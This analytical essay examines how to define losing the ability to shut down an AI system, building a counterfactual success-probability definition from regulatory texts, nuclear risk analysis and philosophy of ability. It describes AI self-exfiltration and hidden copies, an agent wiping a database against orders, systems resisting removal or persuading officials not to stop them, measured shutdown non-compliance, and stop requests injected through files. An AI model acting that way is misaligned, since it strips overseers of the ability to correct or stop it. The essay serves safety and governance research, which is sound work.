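# Counterfactual definitions of losing the ability to shut down an AI system

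## What does it mean to lose the ability to shut down an AI system?

In AI risk research, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is nearly as old as computing, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all voiced it. For decades mostly theorists discussed it, but regulators now address it too. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists loss of control as one of four "systemic risks" that developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models agree to assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Code is voluntary, and following it is one way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they expected the chapter to apply to only 5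 to 15 companies.

Checking whether people can still shut down an AI system is harder than it sounds, partly because of what the system physically is.

### What there is to switch off

A current AI system is built around a model, which is stored as a set of files. The files hold the weights, billions of numbers tuned during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They do nothing until an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre, where a program feeds text in and reads text out. A company with many customers runs many copies at once, on many machines and often at several sites, and starts and stops them throughout the day as demand changes. Stopping one copy is routine and leaves the rest running.

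Weights are data, so they are easy to copy, and a copy works as well as the original on suitable chips. For this reason, companies that sign the Code commit to keeping a secure registry of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. The Code calls it self-exfiltration when a model moves its own weights out of secure storage, and a company must report such a breach within five days of learning about it. If a developer has published a model's weights, no registry can track every copy, since anyone may have downloaded them. The Code's glossary also allows for many versions of one model, some with extra tools and some without safeguards, so "shutting down the model" could mean stopping one version or all of them.

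Much of the current concern is about agents. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal by running code, browsing the web, sending email and operating other software. It needs accounts and credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, and these remain after the process that used them ends. If an agent has rented a server, scheduled a job for next week and started a second agent, killing the first agent's process doesn't stop any of the three.

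A shutdown attempt must mean trying to stop every running copy of the system and keep it stopped. People would have to find the copies, revoke the accounts and deal with stored files that a person or program could load again. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that an out-of-control system would need to operate at global scale. These are also the places where people could act against it. However, he warns that a hostile system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and restart when the emergency measures end.

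The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, reported that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud computing providers' identity checks. In one laboratory study, a model copied what the testers had presented as its own weights to a new server. The replication scores in the review came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. By August, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, described three incidents in which newer models broke through their limits and acted on real systems without specific authorisation. The institute placed these incidents at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, far short of a system nobody can stop.

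### The official definitions

Besides the official bodies, three research organisations have worked on the concept. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research institute, needed a definition for their report on emergency planning, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) needed one for the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared the existing definitions and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

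| Source | What has gone wrong | Whose ability or control? | By what means, at what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "humans" | Not stated |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systems operate outside control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" | "anyone's" | Means not stated; no figure for "extremely costly" |
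| Somani and colleagues | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes | "the human operator" | Not stated |
| Stix and colleagues | Harm that is easy, difficult or impossible to contain | Not stated | Means not stated; containment may come "at great cost" |

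Most of these definitions use words like "ability", "able" and "impossible", so they make claims about what would happen if people tried to shut a system down or bring it back under control, even if they never try. A server log with no shutdown on Tuesday therefore does not prove that nobody could have shut the system down that day. RAND's wording is the exception, since oversight that "fails" sounds like something that has already happened.

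The 2025 edition of the Safety Report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses it. This phrase is also a claim about what people could do, but it is ambiguous. A path may be unclear because it does not exist or because nobody has looked very hard for it. The 2026 Safety Report's wording is better on this point because it describes the situation rather than what anyone knows about it.

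However, it covers two rather different situations. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, for which governments need a response plan, from cases where it would be impossible, for which only preparation beforehand can help. He also argues that preparation can move a scenario from the second group to the first, for example by giving people a physical means of rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure. If he is right, control over the same AI system could be recoverable in one country but not in another, depending on how each has prepared.

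The table's answers to who has lost the ability range from one operator to anyone at all. A customer may be unable to stop an agent that the developer could stop in seconds, and a developer may be unable to stop copies on foreign servers that a government could seize. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes the developer's standpoint. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. On this view, the claim that control has been lost is incomplete unless it specifies who has lost it.

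The *Code of Practice for GPAI* carefully describes a hypothetical attacker for the purpose of protecting weights from theft: the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million and good existing infrastructure, but with no prior access to the target. It could have included a similar description of the people who would try to shut a model down and what they may do, but it doesn't. None of the five definitions specifies whether these people could use only the developer's own controls or could also cut the power to somebody else's data centre.

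### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues approached the problem by looking at outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They placed these along two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more of it.

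The lowest degree, Deviation, covers events that do limited damage and are easy to contain. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. On a literal reading of the EU Code, this counts as loss of control because the user could not "reliably direct" the system, though they doubt that the drafters meant to include it. Bounded Loss of Control covers events that do more than roughly $1.4 billion in damage but that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great expense. The paper adapts this threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take the affected machines offline. The remaining four scenarios are Strict Loss of Control, which is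 permanent and as severe as possible, and all four end in human extinction.

The taxonomy is useful for distinguishing wiped databases from human extinction, but less useful for deciding whether anyone could still stop a given system. Persistence ought to capture that, but the researchers had no separate data for it and used the same economic estimate on both axes, so the graph effectively has one dimension. A system that nobody could shut down, but which had so far done little damage, has no obvious place on it. Stix and colleagues recognize the underlying difficulty, describing loss of control as a "creeping problem" in which the moment of loss is hard to identify and may come well before any damage.

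### Counting an event that comes before the harm

Nuclear engineers have long had a similar difficulty. The public cares about deaths and contaminated land, but a broken pump leads to deaths only if the fuel overheats, radioactive material escapes from the containment building, the wind carries it towards people, and the evacuation goes badly. Much reactor risk analysis therefore stops earlier, at core damage, when the fuel has overheated badly enough to lose its integrity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes how analysts identify the sequences of events that could lead to core damage and estimate the probability of each, so that engineers can see where extra protection would do most good.

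Core damage in this role is a surrogate end state, an intermediate event that a risk assessment counts in place of the final harm. It need not hurt anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979 about half the reactor core melted, and the containment kept in nearly all of the dangerous material. Analysts count it anyway, because the worst reactor accidents pass through it and because its probability depends mostly on pumps, valves and operators, which they can study, and much less on the weather. (How far to trust the resulting figures is another dispute.)

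The case for something similar in AI is fairly strong. Estimates of the final harm are poor. Of Apollo's 40 scenarios, 28 were too vague to cost, and the researchers had to make their own rough calculations for half of the rest. Whether people could still shut a system down is a narrower question, and closer to what engineers and emergency planners know about. Focusing on that question also fits the way safety engineers usually think. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report that the common view treats loss of control as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm, although a minority regards it as a harm in itself.

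The comparison is weaker in two ways. First, an AI catastrophe can happen without anyone losing the ability to shut the system down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term passive loss of control for cases where people rely on AI systems so heavily that they stop exercising real oversight. In such cases, a shutdown might still work if someone ordered it. Second, core damage is a physical event, which engineers can define by measurements such as fuel temperature. Losing the ability to shut down an AI system has no comparable physical measure, and it may not change anything operators see on their screens.

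### Defining the loss by a hypothetical attempt

Under a counterfactual definition, people have irrecoverably lost control of an AI system if a determined and well-resourced attempt to shut it down would fail, whether or not anyone ever makes the attempt. To be usable, the definition must also specify who makes the attempt, what they may do, how much damage they may cause, and what counts as success. The term "prepotent AI", which means systems that all of humanity together could not stop, specifies only who makes the attempt.

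The obvious alternative is to wait until a real attempt to shut the system down fails. The top level of the warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose works roughly this way. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and "corrective measures" are "ineffective", which people would normally learn by trying the measures and seeing them fail. The lower levels give earlier warning, but they are based on signs of trouble, such as deception or unauthorised acquisition of resources. A system could show several of these signs and still be easy to switch off.

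In a hypothetical case, an agent runs only in its developer's data centre until 1 March, when it copies its weights to rented servers under accounts that nobody connects with it. By 10 March there are copies in so many places that no realistic effort would find them all. On 1 May the developer notices something odd and cuts the power, but the copies elsewhere keep running. A definition based on observed failure dates the loss to 1 May at the earliest, while the counterfactual definition dates it to 10 March. The earlier date makes clear when the developer could still have shut the agent down. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

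The developer in this story at least finds out. Uuk and colleagues note that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect an incident after deployment, trace it to its source or recover from it. They conclude that monitoring is necessary but not sufficient at the dangerous end of the spectrum. If nobody detects the problem, nobody attempts a shutdown and no attempt fails, so under a definition based on observed failure, the system counts as under control indefinitely.

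Waiting for failure can also produce false alarms. An attempt may fail because an employee revoked the wrong credentials, or because the company tried for only an hour and had no authority over a cloud provider abroad. Such a failure does not show that a government with a court order and a week to act would have failed too. It would be a serious mistake to declare a system irrecoverable, and perhaps stop trying to shut it down, after one failed attempt.

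## What must a definition based on a hypothetical attempt specify?

A definition that leaves the imagined attempt unspecified can be read in very different ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such definition from a 2024 plan by Harris and colleagues. It describes a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This could mean all the efforts people have made so far or all those they could make.

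### The definition in full

Take a hypothetical actor, A, who begins the attempt now with knowledge K. A may use only the permitted means M, must keep damage and expense under the cost ceiling C, and has time H to finish. A plan covers what A will do at each stage, including how A will respond to anything learned on the way. Each plan has some probability of meeting the success condition S if A carries it out. The success probability q is the highest that any available plan achieves:

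q = max P(S | do(plan)), over all plans open to A given K, M, C and H

The loss of control is irrecoverable if q is below the threshold θ. This notation is used here to make the idea exact, and no official definition uses it. The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means supposing that A carries out the plan. This is different from looking up how often past shutdowns worked, since people may attempt emergency shutdowns mainly when things have already gone badly wrong.

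The closest published formula is in *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026), which studies teams of AI agents that keep learning after deployment. The paper calls an intervention feasible if an authorised supervisor can carry it out within a set response budget, it keeps the worst-case probability of some prohibited effect at or below a ceiling over a fixed period, and it keeps the system's useful service at or above a floor. Control remains as long as at least one feasible intervention exists. The supervisor corresponds roughly to A, and the service floor serves part of C's purpose. A 5% ceiling on the probability of the prohibited effect is like setting θ at 0.95.

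However, Han and Boyle want to restrict one harmful activity while the rest of the system keeps running. Total shutdown always fails their test if the service floor is above zero. A team of agents that anyone can unplug but nobody can restrict selectively is therefore out of control in their sense and has a q close to 1.

### Changing one thing at a time

Changing any one of these items can change the verdict. Suppose an agent has copied itself to rented servers in a commercial data centre abroad, and A may use only its own staff and equipment. If A is the agent's developer, the attempt fails because the developer has no access to the building. If A owns the data centre, the attempt succeeds because a technician can unplug the servers within an hour. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which introduced the term "prepotent AI", uses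 the largest possible actor, a humanity that has suddenly and unanimously agreed to try. Far fewer systems could defeat that actor than could defeat a single company.

What the people attempting the shutdown know matters just as much. A government that can seize any server on its territory will probably succeed if it has the agent's address, but may well fail if it knows only that the agent is somewhere in the country. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing a rogue system through its internet address, and notes that this is much easier if the system occupies a few data centres than if it is scattered across home computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, the AI hosting company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test agents four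 days later. During those four days, Hugging Face could protect its own machines, but it could not have told anyone else which machines to switch off.

Without K, the formula would give answers that are far too high. Almost any system could be stopped by cutting the power at every address on some list, and a maximum over every conceivable plan would include cutting the power at exactly those addresses. A cannot follow that plan without the list, but can follow a plan that starts by searching for the addresses, and the chance that the search fails then lowers q.

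K restricts what A can plan, but q doesn't depend on whether A could prove in advance that the plan would work. Han and Boyle call an intervention effective if it works given what has actually happened in the system, and justified if it would work under every history that fits the supervisor's records. A lost log entry can make an effective intervention unjustified without changing anything about the agents. Since q concerns effectiveness, people could be able to shut a system down without having the evidence to show it.

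The value of q depends on the permitted means, M. Suppose the agent has disabled the software that receives its developer's stop command. If M includes only that software, q is near zero, but if the developer's staff may also cut the power to the building, q is near 1. Whether the means must also be lawful is a separate question. The cost ceiling, C, can determine whether a loss is recoverable. Suppose the agent runs part of an electricity network and can be stopped only by blacking out a city for a day. The loss is recoverable if C allows a blackout of that size and irrecoverable otherwise.

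The time allowed for the attempt, H, can also change the result. If a foreign data centre will act only on a court order, and the order takes ten days, an attempt with three days fails and an attempt with thirty succeeds. Choosing H is awkward because "irrecoverable" suggests that people can never get control back, whereas a low q with H at three days shows only that they can't do so in three days. But the harm may arrive too soon to allow a longer attempt. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) defines control as the capacity to intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome", which suggests setting H by how fast the harm would arrive. It is probably best to give q for several values of H, because a system that people could not stop this week but could stop within a year needs a different response from one that they could never stop.

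### "Determined" and "well-resourced"

A determined actor does not give up the attempt for lack of will. Perez shows why this matters with an example from a railway station in Massachusetts in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and was trapped, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The riders could have stopped it at any time, so a definition of lost ability should not count their failure to act as an inability.

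Critch and Krueger make the same distinction for humanity as a whole. They distinguish AI systems that humanity cannot stop from those that would lead humanity to extinction along a path where people could have prevented it at every point but never did. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) likewise asks what major governments could do if they came to believe that further AI development posed unacceptable risks, whatever they believe now.

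Determination applies only to A, though, so a cloud provider could still refuse to help and a court could still be slow. Nor does it give A any authority. *Who Can Say No?* distinguishes technical control, meaning that someone could in fact stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. Roughly 80% of those involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems. Assuming that A is determined would close these gaps only where the sole thing missing was someone willing to act.

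An actor who gives up because the next step would cut power to three hospitals may still be determined. If C forbids that much damage, the actor has run out of permitted plans. C should be stated separately partly because "determined" could otherwise mean willing to do anything. In that case, q would be high for almost any system that people could destroy, even if they had to destroy much else with it.

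"Well-resourced" is more ambiguous, because it could refer to what A already holds or to what A could raise. Suppose a company has 12 people who can respond to an incident and could hire 500 more within two months. If only the 12 count, the loss may qualify as irrecoverable. Counting the 500 makes sense if H is a year, but not if it is a weekend. The simplest rule is to start from what A holds now and treat raising more as part of the plan, with its own cost, delay and chance of failure. Gruetzemacher's proposed physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure would then count if it already existed or if A could build it within H.

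Under this rule, "well-resourced" adds little once A, C and H are fixed. It is mostly a warning against choosing an actor so weak that its failure would prove nothing.

### What counts as having shut it down

Suppose an agent is running at two sites, both of which A can find and unplug today. It has also left its weights on a server that nobody knows about, with a scheduled job that will load them next month, and it has released a computer worm. The attempt succeeds if S means stopping one copy or ensuring that no copy is running tonight. It fails if S requires that no copy restarts within a year, that nobody still has the weights, or that the harm ends. All of these are ordinary meanings of "shut it down".

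Stopping one copy is too weak an attempt, since the others keep running. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a shutdown procedure for test environments that does more than end the main process. A controller that the agents cannot modify checks records of what they have started, then cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It then looks for saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work. If the records are incomplete, the shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

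What "every copy" covers also depends on what counts as the same system. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, points out that the thing with a coherent set of goals may include shared memory as well as a set of weights, or may be a whole swarm of subagents. If an agent hands its work to a different model, a search for files that match the original weights will miss that model. It's safer for a shutdown test to count subagents as part of the system, as the formal definition of shutdown in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) does.

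Barnett argues that nobody can currently verify that an attempt to destroy a model's weights has removed every copy, even if it has. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so one surviving file can be enough to run the model again.

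If S required the destruction of all stored weights, every widely downloaded model would already be irrecoverable, including old and harmless ones. If S also required A to prove the destruction to a rival government, almost every model would be irrecoverable. Destroying every copy and proving it are real problems for arms-control agreements, but a definition that counts nearly every model as irrecoverable does little to identify the ones people can still stop.

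Requiring an end to all harmful effects is too strict for a different reason. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that shutdown may not undo what an agent has already done outside the evaluator's control, such as changing another organisation's systems or leaking information. The worm in the example would keep spreading after every copy of the agent had stopped. That is a serious failure to contain the worm, but it is a different emergency from a failure to stop the agent.

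There is still a good argument for looking at effects. Han and Boyle describe a delivery system in which some agents plan routes, others check them and others send out the vehicles. At first the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Then the checking agents learn to keep old routes, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, the control still operates but deliveries continue. An observer who checked only that no new routes were going out would wrongly record a success. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about physical shutdown mechanisms, which can interrupt a known component while other instances stay active.

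A reasonable success condition is that every running copy, including subagents, has stopped and that none restarts without A's permission for a stated period, such as a year. Hidden weights then matter only if someone or something is likely to load them.

The definition needs the words "without A's permission" because people often stop systems they intend to use again. Perez reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it had restored access by 1 July. If the aim was to cut off the users for as long as the authorities wanted, restoring access later does not show that the shutdown failed.

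### Choosing the threshold

An invented example shows how these choices work in numbers. Suppose an agent runs at five sites, and A has a 0.9 chance of shutting down each one in time, independently of the others. Success requires all five, so q is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59. With twenty sites it is only 0.12, although A is just as good at shutting down any one of them. (In reality the same mistake might affect several sites at once, in which case simple multiplication gives the wrong answer.)

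Now suppose A must find the sites first and has a 0.8 chance of locating all five. Missing even one means failure, so q becomes 0.8 × 0.59, or 0.47.

| Invented case | q | Verdict at θ = 0.5 | Verdict at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sites, locations known | 0.59 | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Five sites, 0.8 chance of locating all | 0.47 | Irrecoverable | Recoverable |
| Twenty sites, locations known | 0.12 | Irrecoverable | Recoverable |
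| Twenty sites, 0.8 chance of locating all | 0.097 | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable |

At θ = 0.5, uncertainty about the locations of the five sites is enough to make the loss irrecoverable. At θ = 0.1, the loss becomes irrecoverable only with twenty sites and the same uncertainty. With twenty known sites, A would need a success rate of about 0.966 at each to bring q back to 0.5. The success condition matters far more than any of these factors. If stopping one of the five known sites were enough, q would be 0.99999.

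The official definitions offer little help in choosing θ. The EU Code refers to people losing the ability to "reliably" shut a model down, which suggests a threshold not far below 1. The 2026 Safety Report uses the word "impossible", which suggests a threshold close to zero. A system with a q of 0.59 falls between the two, because people could probably shut it down, but not reliably.

The right threshold θ depends on what people will do with the verdict. If it triggers precautions, such as stopping an agent from renting more servers, θ should be high so that the warning comes early. If it leads governments to give up on shutting the system down and to prepare to live with it instead, θ should be very low. Even then, a low q doesn't make an attempt pointless, since a 12% chance of stopping a system that threatens millions of people may be well worth taking.

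Whoever sets θ should do so before estimating q. Han and Boyle recommend defining the prohibited effect before testing, so that nobody can make a design look safe by narrowing the definition later. They add that somebody must be responsible for choosing the risk ceiling and service floor, because that choice determines whose risk and whose service count. The same applies to θ and C. Publishing q along with the verdict also helps, since values of 0.49 and 0.51 describe almost the same situation but can get opposite verdicts.

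### Obedience and the power to impose a stop

Much of the research on shutting down AI systems is about how the systems behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes two strands of it. In one, researchers use the difficulty of shutdown to argue that AI poses an existential risk. In the other, they look for ways to build agents that behave appropriately when people want to shut them down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), an example of the second strand, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to the goal.

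Carey and Everitt give the most careful definition of this sort. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might talk someone out of leaving or open a new chat window after being told to stop. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if someone requests shutdown, the system and its subagents shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping is better in expectation than continuing.
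- **Caution:** shutting the system down would leave the person no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline.

Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Together the conditions guarantee that the system does no harm in expectation. The person asks the system to stop whenever stopping would be better, and it stops. If the person lets it continue, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is at least as good as the neutral baseline.

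The obedience condition resembles q because both concern what would happen if people acted. But obedience requires certainty, and the action it considers is a request, whereas A can also cut cables. Carey and Everitt's model allows for a request that shuts the machine down directly, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. A robot that ignores every order but that anyone can unplug could therefore satisfy their obedience condition. The cost ceiling roughly corresponds to caution, but the counterfactual definition has no counterpart to vigilance because it assumes that A makes the attempt.

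Alex Turner proposed a different condition, non-obstruction, in 2020. An AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, switching the system on leaves people no worse off than leaving it off. Carey and Everitt proved that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in people's goals and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. Non-obstruction therefore requires obedience if it must hold over that whole range of changes, but not if it only has to hold over a narrower one. For example, a system that nobody could stop, but that helped people with everything they currently wanted, would be non-obstructive for those goals and would still count as irrecoverable.

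In practice, too, a model can disobey a shutdown request while people still have the power to stop it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models, which could check that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. When the researchers removed the means of checking, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5% and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. These rates measure obedience. The researchers could have ended any session themselves, whatever the model replied, so q was close to 1 throughout.

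q may also be low for an agent that always stops when its developer tells it to, because the agent may have copies on machines that the developer's message never reaches. If the message does reach every copy, such an agent is easy to shut down, since asking it to stop is one of the plans open to A.

The wrong people may also be able to stop an obedient system. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen in none. If a model stops for anyone, q is high for its developer and equally high for any stranger who can edit one of its files.

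## Is "would succeed if they tried" the same as "able to"?

Under the counterfactual definition, people are able to shut a system down if a determined attempt would be likely enough to succeed. Philosophers have long debated whether ability in general works this way. According to the conditional analysis, someone is able to do a thing if, and only if, they would do it if they tried. David Hume gave an early version in 1748, when he described liberty as a power of acting or not acting "according to the determinations of the will", which he thought everyone has except prisoners in chains. G. E. Moore revived the idea in 1912, but he used "chose" where most later writers use "tried". Kittle (2023) explains in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that people do many things without first choosing to, and that a deliberate choice can even interfere with a skilled performance.

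The conditional analysis explains how someone can have an ability they never use, and it does better than equating what people are able to do with what is possible for them or what they are likely to do. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, gives the example of a five-year-old who throws darts wildly. Nothing rules out a bullseye on her next throw, but few people would readily say that she is able to hit one. The analysis fits that judgment, since she probably wouldn't succeed if she tried. It also fits the case of a professor halfway through a talk, who is able to take off her shoes and leave the room because she would succeed if she tried, though she almost certainly won't.

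Shutdown works similarly. A lucky run of power cuts could stop a rogue agent, but that doesn't mean anyone is able to stop it. A company may be able to switch off its most profitable product in minutes, even if it almost certainly never will.

### People who cannot try

Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection in 1968. In the example, someone has a pathological aversion to red sweets. If she tried to take one from a bowl, she would succeed, since her arm works. But she can't bring herself to try, so she is unable to take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) concludes that psychological obstacles can take away an ability just as external ones can.

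A government could be in the same position. Suppose an AI system runs a country's payment network and, over several months, convinces every minister that switching it off would be monstrous. The ministers have the legal authority, they know where the data centres are, and engineers are standing ready. If they gave the order, the system would be off within an hour, so q is close to 1. But they can't bring themselves to give it, so it is at least doubtful that the government is "able", in the ordinary sense, to shut the system down.

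If the system has misled the actor about where its copies are, the actor will search in the wrong places and q falls, because q depends on what the actor knows. But q stays the same if the system has changed only the actor's willingness to act, because q is calculated on the assumption that the actor carries out the plan.

Donald Davidson thought the problem came from putting an action in the "if" clause, because we can always ask whether the person is able to do that action too. He proposed that someone can do a thing intentionally if they would do it when their desires and beliefs made it reasonable. The usual reply is that the person with the aversion can't have the desire. Likewise, the ministers would give the order if they wanted to, but they are unable to want to.

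Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional and added a second requirement, that trying must be a "close" possibility, meaning one we can't reasonably rely on not happening. To adapt his example, poisonous fumes entering a railway carriage are a distant possibility if the carriage is sealed, but a close one if some luggage happens to be blocking the gap. A permanent aversion makes trying a distant possibility, so Peacocke's test gives the right answer in Lehrer's original case. It gives the wrong answer if the aversion is a mood that comes and goes unpredictably, because trying is then a close possibility even while the mood lasts and the person can't take a sweet. Likewise, a cabinet that is paralysed today but might easily recover tomorrow would pass the test even though it can't give the order today.

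Roderick Chisholm required instead that nothing already in place be enough to stop the person from trying. Kittle's counterexample is a woman who doesn't know that a recent purchase entered her in a prize draw. At 1 pm there is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone her at 1:05 to say she has won a car. She would only have to confirm her details to claim it, and nothing yet rules out her doing so at 1:06. She therefore passes Chisholm's test, but claiming the car is hardly within her power.

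Kittle thinks all such repairs face the same problem. On the usual account, trying to do something is acting with the aim of doing it. So asking whether someone can try means asking whether they can act, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain. Versions that use choosing instead of trying can avoid this circularity, because choosing is a particular kind of act and can have its own account.

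A similar solution is available for governments, where giving an order is a separate event from carrying it out, and different people usually do each. A shutdown definition can therefore be based on what would happen if the order were given, with whether anyone could or would give it treated as a separate question.

### A missed putt and a lucky dart

The conditional analysis also seems too strict. Suppose a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. It is then false that she would have made it if she had tried, so the analysis implies that she was unable to make it, although most people would say that she was able to.

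One defence distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability to serve there and then. The golfer had the general ability to make such putts and lacked only the specific ability to make this one. Likewise, a developer that has shut down hundreds of its own agents may have the general ability to do so but no way of reaching the one now running abroad. The success probability q measures specific ability, because it is the chance that an attempt starting now would stop this system.

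But one failure does not settle even that. If q is 0.9, one attempt in ten fails anyway. Suppose people are 95% confident that q is 0.9 and think that otherwise it is 0.1. After one failure they should still be about 68% confident in the higher figure, whereas people who began at 50% should drop to 10%. (This assumes that the failed attempt followed the best available plan. It also concerns q as it stood before the attempt, which may itself have changed the situation.)

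Lucky successes raise the opposite problem. Anthony Kenny wrote that he could never remember how to spell "seize" and guessed right half the time, but that a right guess didn't show he could spell it. Several recent writers agree that ability requires control. Mandelkern argues that it doesn't, because a conditional meaning better fits people's judgments about how probable ability claims are. A shutdown test doesn't need to settle this dispute, because q records the chance of success directly. An attempt with a one-in-twenty chance of working has a q of 0.05 even if it happens to work.

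### Looking for an action that would work

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) offers the most developed recent repair. It proposes that someone can do a thing if there is some "practically available" action such that they would do the thing if they tried that action. Suppose the golfer aimed to the left of a tree and a gust of wind blew the ball off course. By this definition, he was able to make the shot if aiming to the right would have worked. Mandelkern later added the case of a skilled darts player who sees left and right reversed without knowing it. If she tries to hit the left side of the board, she hits the right, but she can hit the left side by aiming at the right. The formula for q has the same structure, since it takes the best result over many plans.

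It is difficult to say which actions are available. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that they are typically the ones a person could reasonably decide on to reach the goal. Someone with a severe phobia of red sweets could not reasonably decide to take one, so the action is unavailable and the person is unable to do it. Kittle replies that people can have a phobia without realising it. Such a person could reasonably decide to take a sweet and then find that they can't reach for it. Similarly, a new minister might approve a shutdown plan in good faith and then freeze when asked to sign the order.

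In his *Week 3* seminar notes, Mandelkern (2024) takes the available actions to be, by default, those the person can try to do. This gives the right answer about the phobia, but it leaves "able to try" unexplained, which was Kittle's complaint. That is less of a problem for a shutdown definition than for a philosophical theory, because the definition only has to classify situations, not explain the word "able". It can list the permitted means and assume that the actor is willing to use them.

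### A safe with an unknown combination

Someone facing a locked safe with a six-digit combination could dial any of the million possible sequences, but doesn't know which one opens it. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss a version of this problem that Timothy Williamson suggested to them. Lizzie is on a plane that is losing height, facing a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. If she told the crew "I can turn on the autopilot!", they would have good reason to be angry when they learned that she didn't know which button to press. But an onlooker who knew the right button could truthfully say that she can turn on the autopilot and only has to press the seventh button.

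They call these the subjective and objective readings of "can". The subjective reading depends on what Lizzie knows about her situation, while the objective reading depends on all the facts. The formula for q is closer to the subjective reading, since it allows only plans open to the actor given what it knows.

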